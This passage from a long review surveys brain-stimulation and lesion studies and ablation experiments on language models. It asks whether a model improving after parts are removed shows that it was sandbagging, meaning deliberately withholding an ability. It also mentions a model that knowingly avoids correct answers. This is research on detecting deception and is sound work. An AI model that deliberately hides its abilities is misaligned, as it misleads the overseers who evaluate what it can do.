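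Their second study, in 2012, used the nine-dot problem. The solver has to join a three-by-three grid of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which is possible only if the lines extend outside the square. Five of the 11 people who received the real current solved it, while none of the 11 who received sham stimulation did. The neuroscience blog neurochambers (2012) criticized the study on several grounds. The experimenters included no control task, so the current might have made people more alert. They also added 11 more participants without describing how they tested them, and used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and makes significance easier to reach.

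The complaint about the one-tailed test is fair but matters least. A two-tailed test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.035, still below the usual 0.05 cut-off. The missing control task and the small groups are more serious flaws. If two fewer people in the stimulated group had found the solution, the difference would not have been significant on either test.

For 14 years nobody published a direct replication. Then *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) and the 9-dot problem* (Aycicegi-Dinn, Göral and colleagues, 2026) reported two attempts. In the first, one of 24 people solved the puzzle with active stimulation and one of 26 with sham. In the second, which followed the original protocol more closely, two of the 13 people in each group solved it. In total, three of 37 people solved it with active stimulation and three of 39 with sham. At the rate Chi and Snyder found,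 about 17 of those 37 should have succeeded. This is strong evidence that the stimulation does not have the effect they thought it did.

The matchstick result has had a less decisive test. Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, gave 63 people active stimulation in one session and sham in another, at least a week apart. About half had the negative electrode on the cheek, so that the current would affect only the right temporal lobe, and the rest had Chi and Snyder's arrangement. Neither arrangement significantly improved performance on either of two kinds of insight problem. On word puzzles, the group with Chi and Snyder's arrangement averaged 7.3 correct answers with active stimulation and 7.8 with sham. On matchstick puzzles, they averaged 0.72 correct out of two with active stimulation and 0.59 with sham,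 but the difference could easily be chance. The hardest matchstick problems were almost too hard to be useful, since only three of 57 people solved one with active stimulation and nobody did with sham. Aihara and colleagues rightly called the matchstick finding inconclusive.

*TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving* (Salvi, Beeman and colleagues, 2020) also reports a positive result. But a benefit from stimulating the right temporal lobe would suggest that extra activity there helps, which is different from uncovering a skill by suppressing the left.

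### Learning with a suppressed prefrontal cortex

Better evidence comes from studies of how people pick up patterns without trying. Babies learn where one word ends and the next begins partly by noticing which syllables tend to follow each other. Adults can do this too, but not especially well. One theory is that deliberate thinking gets in the way.

Eleonore Smalle and colleagues tested this theory in *Unlocking adults' implicit statistical learning by cognitive depletion* (2022). Thirty-six young adults watched a silent film while listening to a continuous stream of syllables with made-up words hidden in it. Beforehand, some had received theta burst stimulation over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the others over a control region. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is the upper outer part of the frontal lobe and supports planning and working memory. The prefrontal group was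 better at recognising the hidden words afterwards, especially when participants felt they were guessing.

A second experiment used fatigue instead of stimulation. Sixty people did either a hard or an easy memory task before listening, and those left more tired by the hard version recognised more words. This makes the result more convincing than most in this field, because the nonspecific effects of TMS, such as its clicks and taps on the scalp, can't explain why both methods worked.

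Two other studies found similar improvements. Joseph Galea and colleagues reported in 2010 that theta burst stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, given right after people practised a sequence of key presses, improved their later performance of the sequence. Géza Gergely Ambrus and colleagues found in 2020 that slow pulses over both sides of the prefrontal cortex improved learning of patterns in which related items were not next to each other.

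The volunteers could not have known the made-up words beforehand, so the stimulation improved how well they learned them. If any ability was latent, it was the ability to learn in this way. The stimulation probably impairs tasks that require holding information in mind or following a plan, because people need the prefrontal cortex for those. The samples are also small, and a large replication would be useful.

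### When every kind of stimulation helps

Friehs, Ferrante and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation success!?*, expected to make people worse at cancelling a movement that had already begun. Volunteers pressed a key to show which way an arrow was pointing, but on about a quarter of trials a beep told them to stop. The computer adjusted the delay before the beep until each person stopped about half the time. From this delay and the person's usual speed, the researchers could estimate how long stopping took.

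Two regions in the right prefrontal cortex, the inferior frontal gyrus and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, seem to be important for stopping. Thirty people completed four sessions at least a week apart. In one session they had sham stimulation. In two others they received bursts of five rapid pulses at each beep, over the inferior frontal gyrus in one session and the dorsolateral region in the other. In the fourth session, theta burst stimulation suppressed the inferior frontal gyrus before the task, and pulses disturbed the dorsolateral region during it, so that neither could easily compensate for the other. Friehs and colleagues predicted that this combination would harm performance the most.

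| Stimulation | Average time needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Sham | 279 milliseconds |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 233 milliseconds |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 233 milliseconds |
| Both regions | 235 milliseconds |

All three kinds of stimulation made people stop faster, by almost exactly the same amount. If suppressing a particular region had released a hidden ability to stop, the choice of region should have mattered, and suppressing both should probably have had a different effect from disturbing one.

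The most likely explanation is the order of the sessions. Everyone had the sham session first, so by the later sessions they had done the task before and knew what to expect. The first visit also lasted about three hours, twice as long as the others, so people may have been more tired during it. Friehs and colleagues think a practice effect is unlikely, since most studies find that people improve little at this task without repeated training, but accept that they can't rule it out. The pulses may also have made people more alert, or TMS may have some general benefit that doesn't depend on which of the two regions receives it.

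The improvement over sham is far too large and consistent to be random variation, but stimulation always came second, third or fourth, so no statistical test can separate the effect of the pulses from the effect of order. Had the researchers stimulated only the inferior frontal gyrus, they might have reported that suppressing it improves self-control, and the study would have been counted as another case of paradoxical facilitation.

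The same doubt applies to several of the older findings. Snyder's number experiment used real stimulation at only one site. The decline an hour later is evidence against a practice effect, but alertness would also fade over an hour. Smalle and colleagues' result is less open to this doubt because their comparison group received real stimulation at a different site.

### Suppressing the healthy hemisphere after a stroke

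If the two hemispheres inhibit each other, a stroke on one side should leave the other side too strong, and suppressing the undamaged hemisphere should help the patient. The 2010 Scientific American article *Get Better at Math by Disrupting Your Brain* was optimistic that stimulation would let stroke patients recover from neglect, but it also raised the question of what drawbacks such improvements might have. Doctors have since tried suppressing the undamaged hemisphere to treat three common consequences of stroke.

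Researchers treating neglect usually target the left parietal cortex. Giacomo Koch and colleagues (2012) gave 20 patients ten sessions of theta burst or sham stimulation over two weeks, and only those who received real stimulation improved significantly on a standard battery of neglect tests. The same year, Dario Cazzoli and colleagues reported a trial of 24 patients in which eight short trains of theta burst, spread over two days, improved everyday behaviour for at least three weeks. These results are encouraging, but the trials were small, and a 2021 Cochrane review judged the evidence on all non-drug treatments for neglect, including brain stimulation, too uncertain to say whether they work.

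To treat aphasia, researchers have used magnetic pulses to suppress the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area, a left frontal region involved in producing speech. Margaret Naeser and colleagues (2005) treated four patients with long-standing aphasia for ten days. The patients were better at naming pictures two months later, but the study had no sham group. Alexander Thiel and colleagues (2013) ran a sham-controlled trial with 24 patients in the weeks after a stroke. All of them also had speech therapy, and those who received real pulses improved more.

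However, the right hemisphere may help some of these patients. Lutz Winhuisen and colleagues (2005) studied 11 people with aphasia soon after their strokes. In five of them, pulses over the right frontal region interfered with a language task, which suggests that they were using that region to speak. Suppressing it daily might well slow such a patient's recovery. The rivalry model may therefore hold for only some people with aphasia.

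The largest test looked at arm movement after a stroke. In small early studies, slow pulses over the healthy motor cortex had briefly improved patients' weak hand. The NICHE trial, which Richard Harvey and colleagues published in 2018, tested whether patients would benefit in the long run. It enrolled 199 people at 12 American rehabilitation centres, all between three and 12 months after a stroke. Over six weeks they had 18 hour-long sessions of arm training, each preceded by either these pulses or sham stimulation. Six months after treatment ended, the researchers counted how many patients had gained at least five points on a standard 66-point scale of arm function.

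In the group with real stimulation, 67% of patients reached this target, compared with 65% in the sham group. Two other tests of arm function showed no difference either. Without the sham group, the trial would have looked like a success, because two-thirds of the patients improved by a worthwhile amount after stimulation suppressed their healthy hemisphere. Training, time or the attention of therapists would have produced the same improvement.

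One objection was that the sham coil produced a weak electric field, which might have helped the comparison group. Dylan Edwards and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller follow-up trial, E-FIT, with a sham coil that didn't have this problem, and again found no clear advantage for real stimulation. Suppressing the healthy side does not seem to work as a general treatment for a weak arm, though it may help some patients, such as those with a particular pattern of damage.

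### Do inhibitory protocols inhibit?

All these arguments assume that an inhibitory protocol reduces activity in the region under the coil, which is doubtful even in the motor cortex. Masashi Hamada and colleagues (2013) gave theta burst stimulation to more than 50 healthy people and measured the size of their hand twitches before and after. The continuous form was expected to make the twitches smaller, and an intermittent form to make them larger. On average, neither had any effect. Individual responses varied a great deal, and many were the opposite of what was expected.

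The effect can also depend on what the person was doing beforehand. Reinhard Gentner and colleagues (2008) found that a 20-second train of continuous theta burst made twitches larger if the volunteer had kept the hand relaxed, but smaller if the volunteer had first tensed the muscle for several minutes.

Pulses outside the motor cortex don't produce a muscle twitch that researchers can measure. Friehs and colleagues point out that many steps lie between a pulse to the prefrontal cortex and a score on a cognitive task, and that the same pulses can help or harm depending on how active the region already is. They cite reviews in which both "excitatory" and "inhibitory" protocols slightly improved people's ability to stop a movement. Pulses given before the task usually made no difference to stopping, while pulses given during it disrupted performance more consistently.

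Brain scans can check for suppression more directly, but they don't always find it. When Petitet and colleagues scanned 12 people after 15 minutes of slow pulses over the right parietal cortex, they found no significant fall in activity anywhere in the brain, including under the coil, but only a shift in the balance between the two sides. Most of the studies that report better performance took no scans, so the targeted region may have been less active, more active or much the same.

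## Why would losing a part help, and do the reasons carry over to AI models?

A better test score after a brain lesion or a series of magnetic pulses doesn't by itself show why the person improved, and neurologists and psychologists have proposed several explanations. These differ on how quickly the improvement should appear and what should make it go away, so experiments can sometimes distinguish between them. They also differ on whether the person already had the ability beforehand.

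### Release and rivalry

The oldest explanation comes from John Hughlings Jackson, a Victorian neurologist who saw the nervous system as a hierarchy in which higher centres keep lower ones in check. On this view, when a higher centre is damaged, the patient loses whatever it did, and the lower centres it controlled become overactive. Jackson compared this to a country that suddenly loses its government and is left with no ministers and an unruly population. He was mainly explaining symptoms, such as exaggerated reflexes, but release from inhibition could also help with a task that needs the activity the higher centre was holding back.

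If release explains the gain, the gain should appear almost immediately, because the released circuit already exists. Blocking the inhibitory signal should work as well as destroying its source, and damaging the released circuit should eliminate the gain. This account fits well with the cats that could see on their blind side only while part of the opposite hemisphere was cold.

Jackson's inhibition runs only from higher centres to lower ones. In the rivalry model, which the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne proposed in 1977, the two hemispheres inhibit each other. Duecker, de Graaf and Sack explain in *Thinking caps for everyone?* (2014) that, under this model, exciting one hemisphere should have the same effect as suppressing the other. Suppressing both equally should change nothing, because the balance stays the same.

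Nadine Dambeck and colleagues tested that last prediction in 2006. A single pulse over the parietal cortex on either side made people miss targets on the opposite side. When the experimenters stimulated both sides at once, performance returned to normal. If each pulse only disabled something people need to detect targets, two pulses should have been worse than one. This is good evidence for rivalry, although each pulse only cancelled the harm done by the other and did not make anyone better than normal.

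### Distraction, noise and strategy

In 2014 Bruce Luber and Sarah Lisanby reviewed 62 reports that TMS had made healthy people faster or more accurate. According to slides from Duke Medicine, they gave three explanations. They attributed some gains to artefacts of the procedure, and others to TMS directly improving the work of the stimulated region, which involves no loss. They called the third explanation "addition by subtraction", meaning that the pulses disrupt a process that competes with the task or distracts from it.

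Vincent Walsh and colleagues found a clear example in 1998, when they applied pulses to V5, a visual area that analyses motion, while people searched a display for a target. The pulses improved performance when motion was absent or irrelevant, and impaired it when people had to attend to motion. Addition by subtraction predicts this pattern, since the gain should become a loss when the task needs the process that the pulses disrupt. But Walsh and colleagues suggested that visual areas inhibit one another, so this may also be a case of rivalry.

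Pulses might also help by adding noise. For example, a smoke alarm that sounds when its reading goes above 1 will stay silent if a small fire raises the reading from 0 to 0.8. If the reading also jitters at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, the alarm will sound on about 31% of readings when there is a fire and on fewer than 1% when there isn't, which makes it a rough fire detector. If the standard deviation is 2, the figures are 46% and 31%, and the alarm is nearly useless again.

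Engineers call this stochastic resonance. It predicts that a moderate amount of noise will help with weak signals, and that more noise, or a stronger signal, will remove the benefit. Samuel Schwarzkopf, Juha Silvanto and Geraint Rees found roughly this pattern in 2011. Low-intensity pulses helped people detect faint motion, but when the pulses were stronger or the motion was clearer, the pulses only impaired detection. The information was already in the brain, but it was too weak to use without help, and nothing was suppressing it.

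Damage may also force a change of strategy. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* describes a simulated person with two systems for repeating words, one more precise than the other. The simulation uses the precise system when both are intact. When a lesion disconnects the precise system, the other takes over almost immediately, and accuracy settles at about 51% after roughly 400 trials.

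A backup system is much better than losing the ability altogether, but it is still worse than the usual system. Switching strategies can raise a score above normal only if the usual strategy is bad for the test, as it was for the matchstick puzzles. In that case, healthy people should do as well as the patients once someone tells them to try the other approach. Their mistakes should change in kind as well as in number.

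### Relearning after a second lesion

All these explanations assume that the improved performance uses something the brain already had. A second lesion might instead help the brain learn, and Sajid and colleagues built a simulation to show how this could happen. The simulated patient hears a word, repeats it, and finds out whether it was right. It identifies the word by combining what it hears with what it expects from the moment before. Each of these has a weight, called its precision, that starts at 1.

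The first lesion, on trial 1, lowered the precision of hearing to 0.8, simulating damage to the connections between brain regions. Performance dropped, then levelled off after about 40 trials. By then the simulation had become confident in its beliefs about the words, including the mistaken ones, and had largely stopped learning. Two other versions added a second lesion on trial 20, which lowered the precision of expectation slightly in one, to 0.9, and severely in the other, to 0.7. Sajid and colleagues ran each version 50 times.

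| Simulated patient | Average correct after 100 trials |
|---|---|
| No lesion | 95% |
| One lesion | 62% |
| Mild second lesion | 84.5% |
| Severe second lesion | 34% |

The mild lesion helped because it reduced the simulation's confidence in its expectations. New evidence then had more influence, and the connections that the original lesion had weakened could relearn. After the severe lesion, the simulation could not keep a stable estimate of which word it had received. It kept repeating wrong words, and its learning was then based on those errors.

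Sajid and colleagues chose the sizes of the lesions and offer the simulation as an illustration, not as an account of any real patient. Still, it shows that a second lesion can help without uncovering a hidden ability. The first lesion had removed part of the simulated patient's ability, and the patient regained that part through practice.

If relearning is responsible, the gain should come gradually and only with practice. Steven Zeiler and colleagues found something like this in mice in 2016. They gave the mice a stroke in the motor cortex, waited a week and retrained them on a reaching task, but the mice recovered only partly. After a second stroke in a nearby area, nine days of training brought them back to normal.

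### Clicks, discomfort and practice

Some gains come from the click or the feel of the pulses rather than from any effect on the part of the brain under the coil. *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production* (Jodzio, Piai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to check for such nonspecific effects. Volunteers named pictures while receiving pulses at one of three sites and at one of five moments after each picture appeared, and they rated their discomfort at each site from 1 to 10. If the click causes a change, the timing of the pulses should matter but the site should not. If discomfort causes it, the change should be larger at the sites that people rated as worse. Jodzio and colleagues found that nonspecific effects did influence how quickly people named the pictures.

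Viejo-Sobera, Redolar-Ripoll and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Prefrontal Theta Burst Stimulation on Clinical Neuropsychological Tasks*, compared two kinds of stimulation that should have opposite effects. They divided 36 people into three groups, which received supposedly inhibitory theta burst over the left prefrontal cortex, supposedly excitatory theta burst over the same area, or a sham. Both active groups got better at repeating digits backwards and worse at a harder memory task. The sham group improved on the harder task, probably because they had already done it a week earlier. The changes did not differ significantly between the three groups. Since both forms of stimulation had much the same effect, there is no reason to credit suppression with the gain on digits.

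### Gregory's radio

Damage to a brain region can cause new activity even if the region's function wasn't to suppress that activity. The psychologist Richard Gregory made this point in 1961, criticising neurophysiologists who had inferred a region's function in this way. He gave the example of a radio that starts to howl when a resistor is removed. The resistor wasn't there to suppress howling. It limited the current in one part of the circuit, and the whole circuit behaves differently without it. Removing a different resistor might produce the same howl.

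Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, deliberately made a similar mistake. They simulated a chip that runs old video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game from working, but removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happens to need in a way the others don't. By the usual logic of lesion studies, though, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be classed as specific to Donkey Kong. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to a network of brain connections and found that every standard way of inferring a region's function from lesions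 could go wrong.

If an ability improves after damage, that does not show that the missing part's function was to suppress it. The part may have been doing something else, and any suppression may have been a side effect.

Gregory's argument is weaker against conclusions about what the remaining parts can do. A broken radio can howl by accident, but a language model is unlikely to solve 30 maths problems that way. If it solves them with a component missing, the rest of the model must be capable of solving them, because removing a component doesn't teach it any maths. A large gain on a test that is hard to pass by luck is therefore good evidence that the ability was latent, even if nobody knows why the model wasn't showing it.

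### Which explanations apply to AI models?

A language model with fixed weights can't relearn after an ablation, but rivalry between parts doesn't require learning. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* illustrates this rivalry with a network of 19 artificial neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

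One of the network's six possible actions was to do nothing. The neuron for this action had an inhibitory connection to itself, which kept its activity low. Cutting that connection did more damage than cutting any other, because the network then did nothing most of the time and was shot. The experimenters restored its play by also cutting a connection that excited the same neuron. Cutting this second connection alone made no difference, so a researcher who removed one part at a time would have thought it unimportant.

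Something similar can happen in a language model. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 100%, so a component that makes a wrong answer more likely also makes the right one less likely. Most of the other explanations also have at least a partial counterpart in language models.

| Explanation | Is there a counterpart in a model with fixed weights? | Could the ability have been withheld? |
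|---|---|---|
| Release from inhibition | Yes, if one component cancels another's output | Yes |
| Rivalry | Yes, if components favour different answers | Yes |
| Removing a distraction | Yes, if a component adds something irrelevant | No |
| Helpful noise | Only if the noise keeps changing | No |
| Change of strategy | Yes, if the model has another way to do the task | Yes |
| Relearning | No, unless someone retrains the model | No |
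| Nonspecific effects | No arousal, but damage can change how the model formats its answers | No |

Only three of these explanations are compatible with a withheld ability, and all three could also apply without one. For example, Sprague's cats probably improved through release, but their ability was latent rather than withheld, because they never turned towards things on their blind side until they had a second operation.

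The noise that Tice and colleagues added to Mistral Large probably didn't work like the jitter in the smoke alarm, because each altered copy had the same noise for every question.

Experiments on models also avoid several problems that make the human studies hard to interpret. If random sampling is off, any difference between the original model's answers and an altered copy's comes from the alteration. Reverberi and colleagues had to compare patients with other people, and in Friehs and colleagues' study everyone had the sham session first. An AI model also doesn't get tired or become more alert when it hears a machine click, and it has no placebo response to a procedure that it can't detect.

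A researcher can also reverse an ablation exactly by restoring the ablated part and starting a new conversation, because a model can learn from earlier text in the same one. Models don't heal, so a gain that appears immediately after an ablation can't be the result of recovery.

But because models are easy to copy, researchers can try thousands of alterations and report the best, which may have scored well by chance. Suppose 1,000 altered copies of a model all guess at random on 100 four-option questions. The average score will be about 25%, but the best copy will probably score around 39%. To find out whether that copy has really improved, the researcher has to test it on new questions.

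### Self-repair

Although a model can't heal, its later layers can partly make up for a missing component immediately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a language model with 7 billion weights (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured how much each layer added to the score of the model's preferred next word. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with the output that layer had produced for a different prompt.

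In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, which partly made up for the loss. Some feedforward blocks normally lowered the score of the preferred word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The weights hadn't changed. The later layers were computing from a different residual stream, and they went back to normal as soon as the experimenters ended the ablation.

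This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so encourages backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) discuss, as speculation, the idea that each layer refines a running guess at the next word, so that later layers correct the errors of earlier ones.

Rushing and Nanda also showed that self-repair happens when only a single attention head is missing, and on ordinary text as well as factual prompts. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and it was usually incomplete. Sometimes, though, the model overcorrected and gave the correct word a higher score than before, even though the missing head had been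 helping.

Possibly 30% of the repair comes from a simple piece of arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its prediction, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

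change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × the head's contribution

For example, if the original score is 10, the head's contribution is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.06, the change is 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07. Removing a helpful head has slightly raised the correct word's score. This final rescaling multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so it can't by itself turn a wrong answer into a right one. It is therefore less likely to mislead an experimenter who counts correct answers than one who measures scores.

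Self-repair could also keep an ability hidden. If a researcher removes a head that suppresses correct answers, later layers might take over the suppression, just as they take over more helpful work. The test score would stay low, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden ability. Removing several components at once is a better test, but it is more likely to damage the ability itself.

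## Do ordinary language models improve when parts are removed?

Most of the models in this section were not trained to hide anything, yet many of them do better on some test after researchers remove a part. If ordinary models often improve this way, an improvement after removal is weak evidence that a model was sandbagging (withholding an ability).

### Early findings

Two studies found that disabling a single attention head sometimes improved a language model's scores. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed, one at a time, the 96 heads in the part of an English-to-French translation model that processes the English sentence. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. The largest improvement added 0.24 points to a score of 36.05 out of 100, too little for a reader to notice. In *Revealing the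 Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) disabled each head of an early language model by making it spread its attention evenly over the text instead of zeroing it. Disabling the right head raised scores by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. This was the best result among the 12 layers, and the test has only 277 questions, so the gain is about nine more correct answers.

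Larger gains came from trimming a model's weights. A transformer stores its weights in large grids called matrices, and any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced a matrix with a version that kept only its strongest patterns, a method they call LASER. They tested it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, using questions about facts such as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Trimming a single layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%.

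GPT-J must therefore already have stored something about the answers it now got right. Most of the gains were on facts that appear rarely in its training data. Before the trimming, GPT-J usually answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak patterns, GPT-J gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as naming the wrong language. The weak patterns therefore seem to have overridden the little GPT-J had stored about the right answer.

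But the test counts only the first token of the answer, so a sentence that begins with "the" is marked wrong even if it would end correctly. Some of the gain could come from GPT-J giving the answer earlier in the sentence. The trimming also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Removing up to three heads

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) used one set of questions to choose which heads to remove and another to measure the gain, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. They tested SmolLM3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about 3 billion weights.

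For each model and task, they zeroed each of the model's heads in turn (576 or 672, depending on the model) and shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried all 165 pairs and trios from those ten and picked the best set of one, two or three heads. This search used 2,000 questions for most tasks and 374 for programming. With that choice fixed, they compared the altered model with the original on new questions.

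The tasks were doing arithmetic, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing the most plausible continuation of a description (HellaSwag), and writing short Python programs (MBPP). The table shows accuracy on the new questions before and after the removal.

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4% → 83.5% | 89.5% → 90.9% | 68.0% → 74.3% |
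| BoolQ | 82.6% → 84.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 81.3% |
| HellaSwag | 75.8% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 71.6% → 73.8% |
| MBPP | 50.4% → 52.0% | 60.4% → 62.2% | 47.8% → 53.0% |

All 12 scores went up. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, all 12 would rise about once in 4,000 tries, so the effect is almost certainly real. Nine of the 12 gains are small, between 1.3 and 2.5 points. The HellaSwag gains are fairly reliable because that test has more than 10,000 questions. The programming test has only 500, so SmolLM3's gain there is only eight programs and could easily be luck.

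SmolLM3's arithmetic is the exception. Removing heads raised its score by 13.1 points, from 70.4%, and eliminated 44% of its errors. However, the experimenters had switched off SmolLM3's ability to reason in writing before it answers. Its original score may therefore be well below what it can do in ordinary use, and letting it work through each sum might help as much as removing heads. The experiment also doesn't show what the harmful heads were computing.

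### A trade-off between two tasks

Training adjusts every weight to reduce errors, yet it leaves harmful heads in place. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter suggest that such a head may help with some other task, and prove that this can happen in a toy model.

The toy model has three attention heads and learns two tasks at once. Each question contains a shared number, U, which is 1 or −1 at random, and one other number that matters only for that task. In task A, the right answer doesn't depend on U at all. In task B, the right answer includes 2 × U. The model multiplies U by a weight, w, and has to use the same w for both tasks. Once it has learned everything else perfectly, its average squared errors are:

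error on task A = w²

error on task B = (w − 2)²

Task A needs w = 0, which would give an error of 0 on Task A and 4 on Task B. Task B needs w = 2, which would reverse those errors. Training counts the two tasks equally, so it settles on w = 1, which gives the lowest total error, 1 on each task.

Now suppose that one head supplies the whole of w. Removing it sets w to 0, so the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. The total error doubles from 2 to 4, because training had already found the best compromise. Someone who tested only task A would see no error and might wrongly conclude that the model had been hiding some of its ability. The second lesion in Sprague's cats produced a similar trade-off.

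The difficult part of the proof is showing that one head ends up supplying nearly all of w, because only the total affects the errors and the three heads could share it. If all the weights start out very small and random, one head's weight outgrows the others' for each number, and the others contribute almost nothing. Each head is equally likely to end up handling each number. Removing the head that handles U has exactly the effects above if that head handles neither of the other two numbers, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

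This shows that a model can improve at a task when it loses a part, even if its training went perfectly and it was hiding nothing. Real models may not work this way. The toy model has to compromise because it can only multiply each number by a fixed weight. A real language model can distinguish sums from Python code, and could in principle use a head for one but not the other. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter accept that their mechanism may not explain the gains they found in real models.

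One way to test the theory would be to remove the heads that interfere with SmolLM3's arithmetic and measure its performance on other tasks. If the theory is right, it should get worse at one of them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads whose removal badly damages performance on one task but has little effect on unrelated ones. A head that interferes with arithmetic could be important to some other task in the same way.

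### Removing whole layers

In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains by removing entire layers. They tried deleting each layer in turn, permanently removed the one whose absence gave the best score on a set of practice questions, and repeated the process with the remaining layers. They stopped when accuracy fell more than eight points below its starting level. In their main comparison of four models on nine tasks, the best shortened model beat the original every time.

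Their largest gain was on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The accuracy of Lucie, a model with 7 billion weights, rose from 13.0% to 54.0% after it lost eight of its 32 layers. With a different split of the questions, its accuracy rose from 21.4% to 43.0%.

Both of Lucie's original scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that knows the right answers and avoids them can score this badly, as Le and colleagues' model did, but a more ordinary explanation is that some of Lucie's replies didn't begin with a letter. The prompt asked for a single letter, and the experimenters let the model produce only one token, so a reply that began with "The" got no credit even if Lucie knew the answer. Removing layers may mainly have made Lucie more likely to start with a letter. It must also have known many of the answers, because random letters would have scored only 25%,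 but a clearer prompt might have revealed the same knowledge without removing any layers.

Removing the third layer of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, raised its accuracy on a set of hard grade-school maths problems from 39% to 59%. But when the experimenters put eight worked examples in the prompt, the complete model scored 60.7%, and no removal improved on that. Eight examples are too few to teach a model maths, but they do show it how to set out an answer. The experimenters also cut off each solution after 200 tokens, so a wordy one could end before it reached the final number. Removing the layer probably changed how Llama wrote its solutions more than how well it could solve the problems.

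But answer format can't explain all of the gains. Naim and colleagues also scored Llama by which listed option it gave the highest probability, so it didn't have to write an answer. Removing layers still added three to five points on each of four multiple-choice tests. Some gains also remained when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, removing five layers raised Llama's accuracy at judging whether logical expressions were true from 70.0% to 83.6%.

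Still, changing the scoring method sometimes raised scores far more than removing layers did. One of the four tests, Winogrande, asks which of two options fits a gap in a sentence. Llama scored 53.8% when it had to write its answer, hardly better than guessing, but 75.9% when the experimenters compared the probabilities it gave the two options. Removing layers raised the written score by only 0.3 points. Scoring the written answers therefore hid most of Llama's ability on this test, and removing layers revealed almost none of it.

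These experiments also suggest that trade-offs between tasks don't fully explain why some parts of a model hurt its performance. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on a single task, predicting the values of simple linear functions, and found that some of its layers made its predictions worse, even though there was no other task those layers could have helped with.

### Heads, mathematics and collapse

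Some reported gains in mathematics are based on very few problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed attention heads one at a time from four layers of several models and tested each altered model on 500 competition problems. In a small model that specialises in mathematics, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. Only 38 of the 500 problems were in this category, so the gain is at most six problems, and they found the head from the results on those same problems.

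They then trained a system to choose which head to remove for each new problem. On separate test problems, it generally did better than the unaltered model with the same number of attempts. This is stronger evidence that the removals helped, but a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a method can do well by producing more varied answers, even if its typical answer is no better.

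But in three of the models, removing one particular head in the first layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Removing many of the less important heads can do the same. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads in their translation model, starting with the least important, before its performance dropped sharply.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing attention heads in StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, could either improve performance or make it collapse. They trained a separate program to predict, from each head's attention patterns, whether StarCoder2 would fill a gap in a Java file correctly. They then zeroed the heads most useful for this prediction. For each task, they tested the altered models on 1,000 gaps that the original had filled correctly and 1,000 that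 it had filled wrongly.

Zeroing a small number of heads produced up to 271 more correct answers overall. This probably overstates the benefit for everyday programming, because half of the test consisted of known mistakes, which could only get better. Performance collapsed as the experimenters removed more heads. In the two tasks they examined most closely, this happened after about 100 to 400 removals, depending on the model and which heads they chose, and every answer was then wrong. Removing heads at random reduced performance more gradually.

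Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits within the model compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads may let a good circuit prevail, and the collapse would come when the last working circuit breaks. They present this as a guess that needs more research. Whatever the cause, a tester who removes many heads may destroy the ability they are looking for.

### Memorised answers

In most of these cases, nobody knows exactly what the removal uncovered. A much clearer example comes from research on *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts to get them right. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

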